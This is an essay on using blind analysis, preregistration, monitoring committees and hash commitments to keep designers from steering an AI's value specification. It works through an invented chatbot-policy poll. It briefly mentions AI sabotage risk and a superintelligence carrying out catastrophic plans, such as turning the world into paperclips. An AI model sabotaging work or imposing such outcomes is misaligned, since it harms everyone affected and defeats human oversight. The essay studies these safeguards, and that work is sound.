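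Under the physicists' rule, the polling team could not have added the cap on scores after unblinding. Sensible people differ on whether a few strong feelings should outweigh many mild ones, so the team would have had to settle that question before looking at the results. It could still have corrected the sample. With that correction and no cap, the day of rest would have passed by an even wider margin, at 3.87.

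The rule doesn't prevent uneven effort, though. A team that dislikes its answer will search harder for obvious mistakes than a team that likes it, and every mistake it finds may be real. The written list of checks matters because it makes the team do the same checks whichever way the answer comes out.

Physicists can also publish a blind answer and a corrected one side by side, and let readers decide which to believe. The designers of a very powerful AI may not be able to correct it afterwards, so they need to check for errors while somebody can still stop it.

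### Checks that don't use the answer

Blind analysis works in physics because physicists can tell whether a measurement is sound without seeing the result. Roodman says that the number itself, and how well it agrees with theory or earlier results, contains no real information about whether the analysis is correct. That is a little too strong, since a physically impossible answer does reveal an error. But most of the errors described above were found because one part of the data disagreed with another, which the physicists could see without knowing the final answer.

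Some of these checks, such as checking for *coherence*, also work on a value specification. A program can test whether the specification requires two things that can't both happen, such as closing all shops one day a week and keeping pharmacies open every day. It can report the number of contradictions without revealing what they are about. In an extrapolation procedure like CEV, it can also measure how much people's extrapolated wishes agree.

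Stability can also be checked without seeing the answer. Physicists vary their selection rules slightly and see whether the result changes by more than it should. A custodian could reword the poll's questions, reverse their order or use a different half of the respondents, and then tell the designers how many of the 12 successful proposals had changed. If seven of them dropped out when "compulsory" became "required by law", the designers would know, without learning which seven, that their rule was mostly measuring the wording.

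The most useful check may be whether the method recovers a known answer, which physicists test with simulated data. The designers could invent a population of 100,000 people, decide what each of them wants, and simulate a poll in which people in the countryside are harder to reach. They could then compare the poll with how the whole population would vote. If most of the devout live in the countryside, the poll would show less average support for a day of rest than the whole population has. The designers would find the sampling error without looking at any real results.

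Analysts who test their methods on simulated data would find an error only if they thought to simulate it. KATRIN's teams ran such tests for every campaign, but those tests did not catch an error in the fourth.

Test populations are less convincing for an extrapolation procedure. The designers can invent someone like Yudkowsky's Fred and confirm that the procedure gives him the box with the diamond, but they can't know what an invented person would believe about God after another thousand years of thought. To supply an answer, they would have to use their own theory of how people's minds change, and a procedure built on the same theory would then pass.

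Value designers also have nothing like KATRIN's calibration equipment. The experiment could check its readings by firing electrons of known energy into its apparatus, or by releasing a radioactive gas whose emissions physicists had already measured elsewhere. To test a procedure in the same way, value designers would need a person whose fully informed wishes were already known, and they have no such person. The nearest substitute is past changes of mind. A team could give its procedure the opinions that people held before a long public debate and see whether it predicts their opinions afterwards, though the team would still have to assume that the debate had made people wiser.

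A specification can also pass all the available checks and still be terrible. A plan to turn the world into paperclips is coherent, and it may stay the same however anyone words the instructions. Tests on invented populations might expose the fault that produces such a plan, if the fault affects them too. If the fault appears only when a superintelligence runs the procedure on real people, someone would have to look at the result to find it.

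The checks that do work are best at finding technical faults, such as a bad sample, sensitivity to wording or a coding error. They can't determine whether the polling team should cap its scores. Even if the team simulated a million populations with and without the cap, and learned exactly what the cap did in each, it would still have to decide whether that was fair.

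## Whether people keep to what they committed to in advance

The polling team could promise to accept whatever the custodian reveals, but blinding achieves little if the team breaks that promise when the answer is a compulsory day of rest. Physicists who work blind customarily publish whatever they find unless they discover an obvious mistake. Psychologists, medical researchers and AI companies have put similar promises in writing, so others can check whether they kept them.

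The most common promise of this kind in research is *preregistration*. Before researchers see their data, they post their hypotheses and analysis plan on a public website, with a date. In a *registered report*, they also send the plan to a journal. Reviewers can ask for changes, and before anyone knows the results, the journal agrees to publish the study if the researchers follow the plan.

Researchers who preregister usually haven't seen any data and have to foresee every problem, while those who work blind can study a disguised version of the data and keep improving the analysis until the unblinding. If the polling team had preregistered its rule and later noticed that it had reached too few rural people, it would have had to depart from its plan to correct the sample. A blinded team could make the correction freely, because it wouldn't know which proposals would gain from it. *Flexible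 Yet Fair* recommends blinding to psychologists for this reason.

Preregistration lets anyone compare the finished study with the public plan. A registered report also commits the journal to publishing the study regardless of the result. Blinding alone doesn't stop a journal from rejecting a dull result, or a team from leaving an unwelcome one unpublished.

### Fewer successes after registration

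Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had publicly registered the main outcome before publication for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

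A heart trial may measure many outcomes, such as heart attacks, strokes, deaths and blood pressure. A useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of seeming to help on any one outcome, but a 22 percent chance of seeming to help on at least one of ten unrelated outcomes. Researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results can choose one on which the drug seemed to help.

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to present that as the main result, between 48 and 56 percent of the later trials would have counted as successes, compared with 57 percent of the earlier ones. This comparison is the best evidence that registration made the difference.

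Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. For example, the later trials were no less likely to compare a treatment with a placebo. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so new treatments had less benefit to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show what caused the change.

Their list of trials also shows that 18 of the 25 registered ones were first funded before 2000, when the registry opened, so those researchers can't have registered there before they began. They could still have committed in time, since a trial can run for years before anyone involved in the analysis sees which patients are doing better.

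*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers in the field, chosen at random. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

Journals' preference for successes could explain that whole gap, even if researchers steered none of their results. Suppose psychologists run 100 honest studies and 44 of them succeed. If journals publish all 44 successes and only two of the 56 failures, 96 percent of the published studies will be successes.

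Psychologists may also use registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Forty-one of the 71 reports were replications, which repeat an earlier study, often because someone suspects it was wrong. However, only half of the other 30 supported their hypotheses, so replications explain only a small part of the gap.

Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish seems to do less. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how often they succeeded or in how large their effects were. An earlier comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found fewer successes among preregistered studies, 64 percent against 79 percent, but it counted registered reports as preregistered.

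The same weakness could affect an AI company. Its designers might sincerely commit to a specification, while their managers, who have made no commitment, wait to see the results before deciding whether to use it.

### Departures from the plan

Researchers often don't follow the plans they preregister. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all of its departures and nine disclosed none. The most common departures were changes to the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the statistical analysis.

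These were among the first studies to earn the badge, so some of the researchers may have been careless or inexperienced. But van den Akker and colleagues checked 300 psychology studies and also found that undisclosed departures were common. Many plans gave so little detail that it was hard to tell what would count as a departure.

Researchers can depart from a plan without steering the results. A researcher who planned to recruit 200 people and got 190 has departed from her plan, probably without favouring any hypothesis. These counts aren't enough to detect steering, because they don't show whether departures tend to move results toward what the researchers hoped for.

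Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) looked for steering more directly, using 15,992 test results from randomised trials in economics. Researchers usually call a result significant if it passes a fixed threshold. If nobody steers, results just above the threshold should be about as common as results just below it. An excess just above it suggests that some researchers adjusted their analyses until their results passed, or that journals rejected the near misses.

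Registration alone did not reduce this pattern, but studies that also had a detailed analysis plan showed less of it. An economist can register a trial by writing that it will measure how cash payments affect families' welfare, which leaves her free to decide later what counts as welfare. A detailed plan requires her to name the survey question and the statistical model. Economists who write detailed plans may be more careful in general, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

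Even prominent supporters of preregistration can get this wrong. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 16 findings that four laboratories had discovered and then retested. They reported that 86 percent of the repeat tests succeeded, and credited rigorous methods, including preregistration. One of the researchers was Brian Nosek, who co-founded the organisation that runs the registry many psychologists use.

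"High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable" stated that the researchers had preregistered their analyses. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, looked for a preregistered plan to test the paper's central claim and couldn't find one. The project had originally set out to study whether effects shrink as scientists keep repeating an experiment. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, partly because its editors were concerned that the researchers had chosen outcome measures and analyses when they already knew the data. The researchers accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong and called it an honest mistake, but they disputed the other criticisms.

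The researchers changed their question despite the registry, but two outsiders used the registry to discover the change. If the designers of an AI's values commit in private, nobody outside the company can discover whether they later depart from what they committed to.

Some departures from a plan are improvements, so forbidding them all would be a mistake. Willroth and Atherton (2024) offer researchers a template, based partly on a survey of 34 journal editors, for reporting what they changed. Reporting a change helps readers judge it, but they still have to guess whether the researchers would have made it if the results had been different.

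### Preregistering against working blind

Alexandra Sarafoglou, Suzanne Hoogeveen and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers tested preregistration against blinding in an experiment reported in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023). They gave 120 teams the same data from a survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries. They asked the teams whether religious people report greater well-being, and whether this depends on how normal it is to be religious where they live.

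The organisers had 61 teams preregister their analyses before getting the data. The other 59 developed their analyses on an altered version of the data. A common alteration is to shuffle one column, such as the well-being scores, among the participants. Analysts can then see missing answers, odd values and badly worded questions, but not whether religious people are happier. Both groups submitted a plan, received the real data and carried out the plan.

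Blinded teams departed from their plans less often than preregistered teams. The estimated chance of a departure was 20 percent for blinded teams and 38 percent for preregistered ones, according to the researchers' summary, Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*. The published analysis found that the data were about 71 times as likely if blinding reduces departures as if it doesn't.

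The difference was clearest in choices that depend on what the data look like. Eleven teams changed their rules for excluding participants, and ten of those had preregistered. Nine changed how they measured religiosity or cultural norms, and eight of those had preregistered. People who see a disguised version of the data before writing their plan can fit these choices to it, so they have less need to change the plan later.

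Sarafoglou and her colleagues expected blinding to save time, but both methods took about the same time. They also found no clear evidence that the blinded teams felt the work took less effort.

The experiment doesn't show which method produces more accurate answers. Every team committed to a plan before seeing the real result, so there was no comparison group that could see the results while planning its analysis, and the researchers relied on teams to report their own departures from the plan. On the first question, all 99 teams whose results could be put on a common scale found that religious people reported greater well-being, so a team hoping for the opposite would have struggled to get it by any reasonable method.

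Blinding might also help people who want different answers to work together. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, discuss using it between scientists who made a discovery and those trying to replicate it. The two sides could argue about the analysis before either knows which side it favours, much as rival AI projects might agree on a procedure before knowing its result. This requires both sides to take part. When some of the original scientists didn't answer repeated emails, the organisers let the replication teams go ahead without their permission.

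### Committees that look early

Medical researchers sometimes have to look at results before a trial ends, because patients could be dying from the treatment or from not getting it. If the company paying for the trial saw these results, it might stop the trial while its drug was ahead by luck, and doctors treating the patients might stop enrolling people in the group that was doing worse.

Many large trials appoint a *data monitoring committee*, usually a few independent doctors and a statistician. The committee sees the results for each group at set times, while the sponsor and the trial's doctors normally don't. Before the trial begins, its organisers write down when the committee will look and how strong the evidence must be before the committee recommends stopping. After most meetings, the sponsor hears only that the trial should continue.

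Each extra look at the results raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers test a useless drug once, at the end of the trial, they have a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a significant effect. If they test it at five evenly spaced times and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14 percent. To keep it at 5 percent, they have to make the tests harder to pass.

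Statisticians usually express the threshold as a p-value, the probability that a useless drug would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The table shows two ways to divide the 5 percent among five looks, each named after the statisticians who devised it.

| Look | Pocock's threshold | O'Brien and Fleming's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
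| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds make it very hard to stop a trial early, but the final test is nearly as easy to pass as it would have been with no early looks. Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop early, but a drug with a modest real benefit is more likely to fail the final test.

The PREVENT trial tested a low dose of the blood thinner warfarin in people who had already had a blood clot in a vein, and it stopped early. By then, 37 of the 253 patients taking a placebo had developed another clot, compared with 14 of the 255 taking warfarin. The patients on the placebo could then get an effective treatment.

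When the trial stopped early, eight patients on the placebo and four on warfarin had died, too few to show whether the drug saved lives. Kaplan and Irvin note that the trial might have shown this if it had run its full course. Trials stopped early for benefit also tend to overestimate that benefit, because a committee is more likely to stop a trial when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

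An AI project could use a similar committee to look at a preview of what its specification would produce. Its job would be harder than that of PREVENT's committee, because blood clots are easy to count and everyone agreed beforehand that they were bad. Few outcomes in a preview would be as clear, apart from ones such as everyone's death.

When a trial ends early, the researchers publish and move on, whereas an AI team would probably revise its specification and try again. The team would therefore have to count its attempts as well as the number of times it looks at the results.

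### A promise to pause

In 2023, many leading AI companies also made voluntary public commitments to the White House about safety and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had carried these out, with scores from 13.3 to 83.3 percent. Only five companies got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Some low scores may reflect secrecy or vague wording rather than broken promises.

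Anthropic made a potentially far more costly promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023. The policy listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. If the company's ability to build models outran its safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

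The second version of the policy, from 2024, contained an escape clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this clause made all the commitments conditional in principle.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. The stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or if all its main competitors can show that their most capable models are safe and it can't yet do the same.

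Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved much harder than expected. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argues in the policy that the world could become less safe if it paused while less careful companies carried on.

These are serious reasons, but the timing also matters. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out was getting harder. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before the threshold required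 it, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work.

Smaller changes followed a similar pattern. Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of the policy in the first year. In one case, it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing makes the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter security standard into effect, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered certain threats from insiders. Each change may have been reasonable, as the polling team's cap was, but the company made each one when the existing rule was about to become a burden.

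Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had let people rely on the promise. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he and thezvi say the company should still answer for breaking its word.

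Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather a company admit that it won't than leave in place a promise it won't honour. Anthropic also explained its reasons and logged its changes, which is more than many of the psychologists in Claesen and colleagues' study did. But this openness wouldn't help a rival AI project that had agreed to a blind procedure only because it thought the other side was bound by it.

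Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. People who promise to act on a measurement can therefore be biased when they take it themselves. Value designers who had agreed to start again after a failed test would have the same incentive to find that they had passed.

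Anthropic can change the policy without any outsider's consent. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version of the year (Anthropic, 2026). One update let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but the version history lists no veto over changes to the policy.

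On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that it will last longer if the company isn't satisfied by January. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

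So a company can hold back without having promised to. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay did not hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9 percent that day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that if the company stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop", but he doesn't say what evidence would end that belief.

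Anthropic chose this delay because its leaders thought it was wise. Value designers who had agreed to accept a result before seeing it would have to keep that commitment even when they thought doing so was unwise, and the delay isn't evidence that they would.

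## A blinded procedure for specifying an AI's values, and how it would fail

A laboratory that wanted to try blinding could start with a commitment small enough to keep, such as one decision about one version of a chatbot. The laboratory, poll and figures in this illustration are invented, but the steps come from cosmology, clinical trials and psychology.

The chatbot needs a policy for each of 20 contested questions about religion. For example, when someone asks about fertility treatment, it could mention religious objections or give only the medical facts. Each question has two possible policies, one that devout people tend to prefer and one that secular people tend to prefer. The laboratory plans to ask 400 devout and 600 secular people which policies they could accept and which they prefer.

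*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI for people who disagree, points out that different ways of combining opinions encode different moral priorities. The laboratory has to choose among four rules:

- The *average* rule picks the policy that more people accept.
- The *consensus* rule multiplies the share of devout people who accept a policy by the share of secular people who do, and picks the policy with the higher product.
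- The *max-min* rule scores each policy by its acceptance in whichever group likes it less, and picks the higher score.
- The *lottery* draws one respondent at random for each question and adopts the policy that person prefers.

On the fertility question, suppose 95 percent of devout people and 40 percent of secular people could accept a policy of mentioning the objections, while 45 percent of devout people and 80 percent of secular people could accept a policy of giving only the medical facts. Suppose also that all devout people prefer the first policy and all secular people prefer the second.

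| Rule | Mention objections | Medical facts only | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 62% | 66% | Medical facts only |
| Consensus | 0.38 | 0.36 | Mention objections |
| Max-min | 40% | 45% | Medical facts only |
| Lottery | 40% chance | 60% chance | Either |

The designers could defend any of these rules, so if they saw this table for all 20 questions, they could pick the rule whose results they preferred and justify it afterward.

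### Choices to write down before the poll

The rule is only one of many free choices. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) made many such choices when they trained a model on principles from 1,002 American adults. They gave participants 21 example statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's constitution. Of the 1,127 statements people submitted, they kept 275 after removing duplicate, offensive and irrelevant ones. They used a program to sort participants into two groups by how they voted, and scored each statement with the consensus formula.

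Huang and colleagues kept the 95 highest-scoring statements, to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution. This put the threshold at 0.723, roughly the score of a statement that 85 percent of each group agrees with. They acknowledged that there was no "true" threshold, and that merging and rewording the statements gave them further room for judgement. They set their rules for removing statements in advance and had several people merge similar ones independently.

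Other researchers would have set up the process differently. *Habermolt* (2026), which has AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, compares ten methods that vary in who writes the candidate statements and who chooses among them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating the choice of principles as an election with several winners, and objects that Huang and colleagues' process has no formal guarantees. The choice of model can also matter. When OpenAI used a model to turn public opinion into proposed amendments, it warned that a different model might have produced different amendments.

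The laboratory lists every choice it can think of, including the options it rejected. It also decides which checks a rule must pass. For example, rewording a question shouldn't often change the winner, so a rule will fail if rewording changes the winner on more than four of the 20 questions.

Some checks are hard to reduce to a number. Abbott, Aguena and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results*, required one test to move their results by less than 0.3 standard deviations. For several others they couldn't say what should count as a pass, so they agreed to investigate only if the results moved by more than three standard deviations. A limit that loose will catch only large faults, but because it is set in advance, the team can't loosen it further when they are eager to finish.

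The laboratory also has to define a catastrophic result. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) offers a useful model. Voters report how much they value each option and which options they consent to, and society excludes only the indefensible ones. The laboratory could call a result catastrophic if a rule picks a policy that fewer than 10 percent of either group accepts, or one that puts someone's life at risk.

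That definition could favour one side. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting who sets such limits and whether they suppress some groups more than others. Someone outside the team can check this without revealing the answer. They could report, for instance, that the limits ruled out six policies that one group preferred and only one that the other preferred.

### What a published hash proves

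The laboratory puts all of this in a file and publishes the file's *hash*, a short string of characters that a program called a hash function computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string, but changing one comma produces a completely different string. There is no publicly known, practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

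When the laboratory later releases the file, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, the laboratory had written exactly that draft by the day it published the hash. Nobody outside the laboratory can read the draft before the release. A laboratory with no need for secrecy could publish the draft instead of the hash.

A hash can reveal the contents of a short file. If the file contained only the name of the chosen rule, an outsider could compute the hashes of "average", "consensus" and the other names and see which one matched. The laboratory prevents this by adding a long random number to the file and releasing the number with the rest of the file.

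A matching hash also doesn't prove that this was the only draft. The laboratory could publish hashes of 16 different drafts and later open the one whose results it liked, and that choice would give it four bits of steering. It should therefore number its hashes, publish them in one place and promise to open them all. A hash doesn't show that the designers hadn't already seen the results, either. The best protection against that is to publish the hash before the poll takes place, because there are no results yet.

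### What the designers see

A custodian, whom *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* calls a "data guardian", now runs the poll and applies the four rules. For each question, the custodian secretly flips a coin. Heads means devout people are group A and secular people are group B, and tails means the reverse. The custodian publishes a hash of the list of coin flips so nobody can change the list later without being detected.

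The table shows five of the questions under one rule. The designers see only the last three columns.

| Question | Whose policy won (hidden) | Coin (hidden) | Winner shown | Margin | Rewordings that change the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Devout | Heads | A | 14 points | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | Secular | Heads | B | 3 points | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | Secular | Tails | A | 21 points | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | Secular | Tails | A | 8 points | 2 of 10 |
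| 5 | Devout | Tails | B | 11 points | 1 of 10 |

The designers can see that the rule barely settles question 2 and that its answer there depends on the wording. They can't tell whom the rule favours, because even if secular people had won all five questions, every pattern of As and Bs would be equally likely.

Suppose a designer recognises question 3, because she remembers a survey in which secular people won a similar vote by about 21 points. She then knows that A means secular on that question, but she still doesn't know what the labels mean on the other 19. If the custodian had flipped a single coin for the whole table, she would know every winner.

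She still learns something, because the labels for question 3 are the same under all four rules, so she can see which rules decide that question in favor of secular people. If two do and two don't, she can narrow the four rules to two, which is one bit of steering.

She can also make a better guess about the other questions. Suppose she had thought a rule was equally likely to give secular people 70 percent of the questions or 30 percent. After seeing it give them question 3, she should expect them to win 58 percent of the rest, up from 50. If she recognised five questions and secular people had won all five, she should expect them to win 69 percent of the rest.

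The custodian can make questions harder to recognise by shuffling their order and reporting margins only as small, medium or large. Flipping a new coin for each rule would hide more, but the designers could no longer see where the rules disagree, so the custodian would have to tell them how many disagreements there were.

Teams analysing the same data can also reveal results to one another. In *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (Dalal, Li and colleagues, 2023), several groups of astronomers analysed the same survey. Each group received its own three versions of the data, disguised much as in the Kilo-Degree Survey. Each group's data also had a different set of secret changes, so that no one could find the true version by comparing notes.

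### Debugging, committing and keeping a log

The designers test their program on invented populations whose opinions they chose. One test has two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of people accept their own side's policy and 40 percent accept the other side's, so both policies should average 60 percent. But the designers also make one group leave 30 percent of its answers blank and the other 10 percent, and the scores come out at 46 and 50. The program was counting blanks as refusals, which would hurt any group that skipped questions it found offensive. The bug would also have distorted the comparison between rules, because it can change which policy has the higher average but not which one wins under the consensus rule, where it shrinks both policies' products of group acceptance rates by the same proportion.

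Before committing, the laboratory invites devout and secular critics to examine the code and the disguised results, because objections are easier to believe when critics raise them before they know the real results. When Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen helped repeat some published experiments, the original researchers raised many of their objections, about coding errors and data quality, only after they had seen the new results.

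Suppose rewording changes the winner on two of the 20 questions under the consensus rule, three under the average rule and seven under max-min. Rerunning the lottery changes about ten even without rewording, because two people drawn at random from a population split 60 to 40 will disagree 48 percent of the time. Max-min and the lottery fail the check. The designers choose consensus because they think a policy should have to be tolerable to a minority. They publish a hash of the final version, and then the custodian reveals the winners. Comparing the two files later will show everything that changed while the team was blind.

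Clinical trials follow a similar order. According to *Addressing researcher fraud*, a second programmer checks the analysis programs and the team corrects its data before anyone learns who received which treatment. The team then locks the database, and any later change needs a detailed justification and authorisation.

The laboratory's log should record who proposed each later change, whether they had seen the results, and which winners it altered. Readers can then check whether the changes tend to favour the designers' own side. Of ten changes that alter the balance between the groups, at least nine would help that side by chance alone only about 1 percent of the time.

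Some late changes are innocent. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* describes a preregistered study with a blind analysis. After lifting the blind, the researchers found a typo in the code that labelled the types of stimulus, which they corrected and reported. There was only one sensible correction, so they could not use it to steer the results.

### What it would cost

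The custodian is an extra staff member, and clinical trials already employ people in this role. The *BOTS guidance* from NCTU, a British clinical trials unit, describes a separate statistician who can see which treatment each patient received but isn't part of the group managing the trial.

Other studies give some idea of the time involved. In *Two Independent Prospectively Planned Blinded Weibull Statistical Analyses of Flexural Strength Data*, a study of ceramics, a supervisor kept the key while two statisticians, who were not allowed to talk to each other, worked on the coded data for up to three weeks. In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, the blinded teams planned for an average of 19 hours and the preregistered teams for nine, though their total time was similar.

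Disguises that use decoys take more work. In *Brain and psychological determinants of placebo pill response in chronic pain patients*, a colleague labelled the patients in three different ways, only one of them correct, and the researchers ran every analysis three times. If the laboratory did the same and had to train a model for each of its four rules, it would need 12 training runs, whereas swapping the names of the winners requires no extra runs.

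The procedure would require roughly two more people, a custodian and a second programmer, and a delay of about a month. An AI company could easily pay the salaries, but the month would be harder to spare because the leading companies are so closely matched. The laboratory would probably also miss some subtle errors it would have noticed had it seen the winners. None of these studies gives a rate for such misses.

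### Results the designers can work out anyway

Before unblinding, the custodian should ask each designer to guess who won each question. A designer who gets 15 or more of the 20 right has probably seen through the disguise, since random guessing would do that well only 2 percent of the time.

A designer may have worked out which group a rule favors just by reading it. Under the average rule, secular people win whenever the two groups are equally attached to their own policies, because there are more of them. The consensus rule doesn't depend on the size of the groups. A secular designer can therefore prefer the average rule, and a devout designer the consensus rule, without seeing any results. The custodian can't hide this, but the laboratory can ask its designers which rule they would choose for an invented country with 600 devout people and 400 secular ones. If a designer switches rules,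 she was probably thinking about who would win.

Earlier models may also have revealed the answers. If last year's chatbot used the average rule, its designers have spent a year seeing its answers about fertility treatment. Abbott and colleagues had a similar problem because the collaboration had already published results from some of the same data. They could no longer disguise the measurements, so their software shifted the final numbers by random amounts before saving them. If this leak has occurred, designers will guess better on questions an earlier model has answered than on new ones. The laboratory could choose its rule using only new questions, but designers who know a rule's answers to the old ones will still have some idea of its answers to the new ones.

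Blinding also does not remove values that the designers built in at the start. They chose the 20 questions and wrote both policies for each. A secular team might write a moderate policy for its own side and an extreme one for the other, and every later step would carry that bias forward. To test for this, the laboratory can ask devout and secular outsiders to write their own versions of the policies. If the custodian finds that nine of the 20 winners change, the original wording determined much of the outcome. The laboratory should then use policies that each side has written for itself.

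### Leaks and pressure from other people

A custodian who knows the results may give them away without meaning to. The statisticians in the ceramics study could take questions to the supervisor, who knew what every code meant, and they might have learned something from a pause before an answer. In the laboratory, one sign of such a leak would be that the designers' guesses about the results improve after they meet the custodian.

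They could communicate only in writing, or software could do most of the custodian's work. In *A fully automated, transparent, reproducible, and blind protocol for sequential analyses*, Beffara Bret, Beffara Bret and Nalborczyk propose automating the whole process. Whoever runs the computer could still look, so the laboratory might divide the key between two people. For each question, each person would hold a 0 or a 1. Matching numbers would mean heads and different numbers would mean tails, so neither person could decode anything alone.

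Rivals that don't blind put pressure on the laboratory because they can release their chatbot a month earlier and tune its answers to whatever their customers like. The laboratory will know that this pressure is affecting it when managers start asking the custodian for an early look. It can reduce the pressure by blinding only its most contested decisions and keeping each round short.

An agreement between companies would help more. Hashes would let each company check the others' commitment dates without reading their drafts. But a company could look at its results before publishing its hash, so the companies would also need a custodian they all trusted.

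### Faults and harm behind the disguise

Many bugs tilt the results consistently toward one group, and the coin flips hide that tilt. Suppose the designers had never thought to invent people who leave answers blank. Under the average rule, the bug would push question after question toward secular people, but the designers would see a reassuring mixture of As and Bs.

To detect this, the custodian could report how many questions the more successful group won, without naming the group. If that group won 17 of the 20 but wins only 12 in an invented population with the same opinions, the program or the poll is faulty. Under the average rule, though, the designers would immediately guess that the group was secular, so the custodian should give the figure to a separate debugging team that has no say in which rule the laboratory chooses.

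People could also be harmed while the results are sealed. Suppose the laboratory tries its rules on a test version of the chatbot, and one rule makes it encourage religious fasting without mentioning the danger to people with diabetes. The designers don't know that the rule produced this policy. Complaints would be the first sign, but they would also reveal the policy, so someone other than the designers has to read them.

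Clinical trials prepare for such cases with a *code-break procedure*. The encyclopedia article *Blinded experiment* explains that this procedure allows early unblinding only in an emergency, and that researchers must document and report any unblinding. The laboratory's custodian could stop the test and reveal only the fasting question, keeping the other 19 hidden.

A custodian with strong opinions might see emergencies mainly in policies he dislikes. Requiring a second person to agree would make this less likely, as would using the definition of catastrophe that the laboratory wrote beforehand. But nobody can list every danger in advance, so the two people should be able to stop a test for a reason that isn't on the list, though they should not be able to change the rule.

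### When there is no second attempt

The laboratory can correct some of its mistakes, because a team that commits for six months and finds that it chose badly can choose again with new questions and a new poll. The same procedure would be much weaker if a very capable AI extrapolated humanity's wishes once and acted on them permanently, as it might under CEV.

First, the custodian might not understand the result. The disguise works because each question has two known policies and anyone can see which one won. A plan for the next thousand years wouldn't come in that form. Suppose the plan is to copy everyone's mind into a computer and destroy their bodies. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as the death of everyone on Earth, so even with a short list of catastrophes, the custodian wouldn't know what to do.

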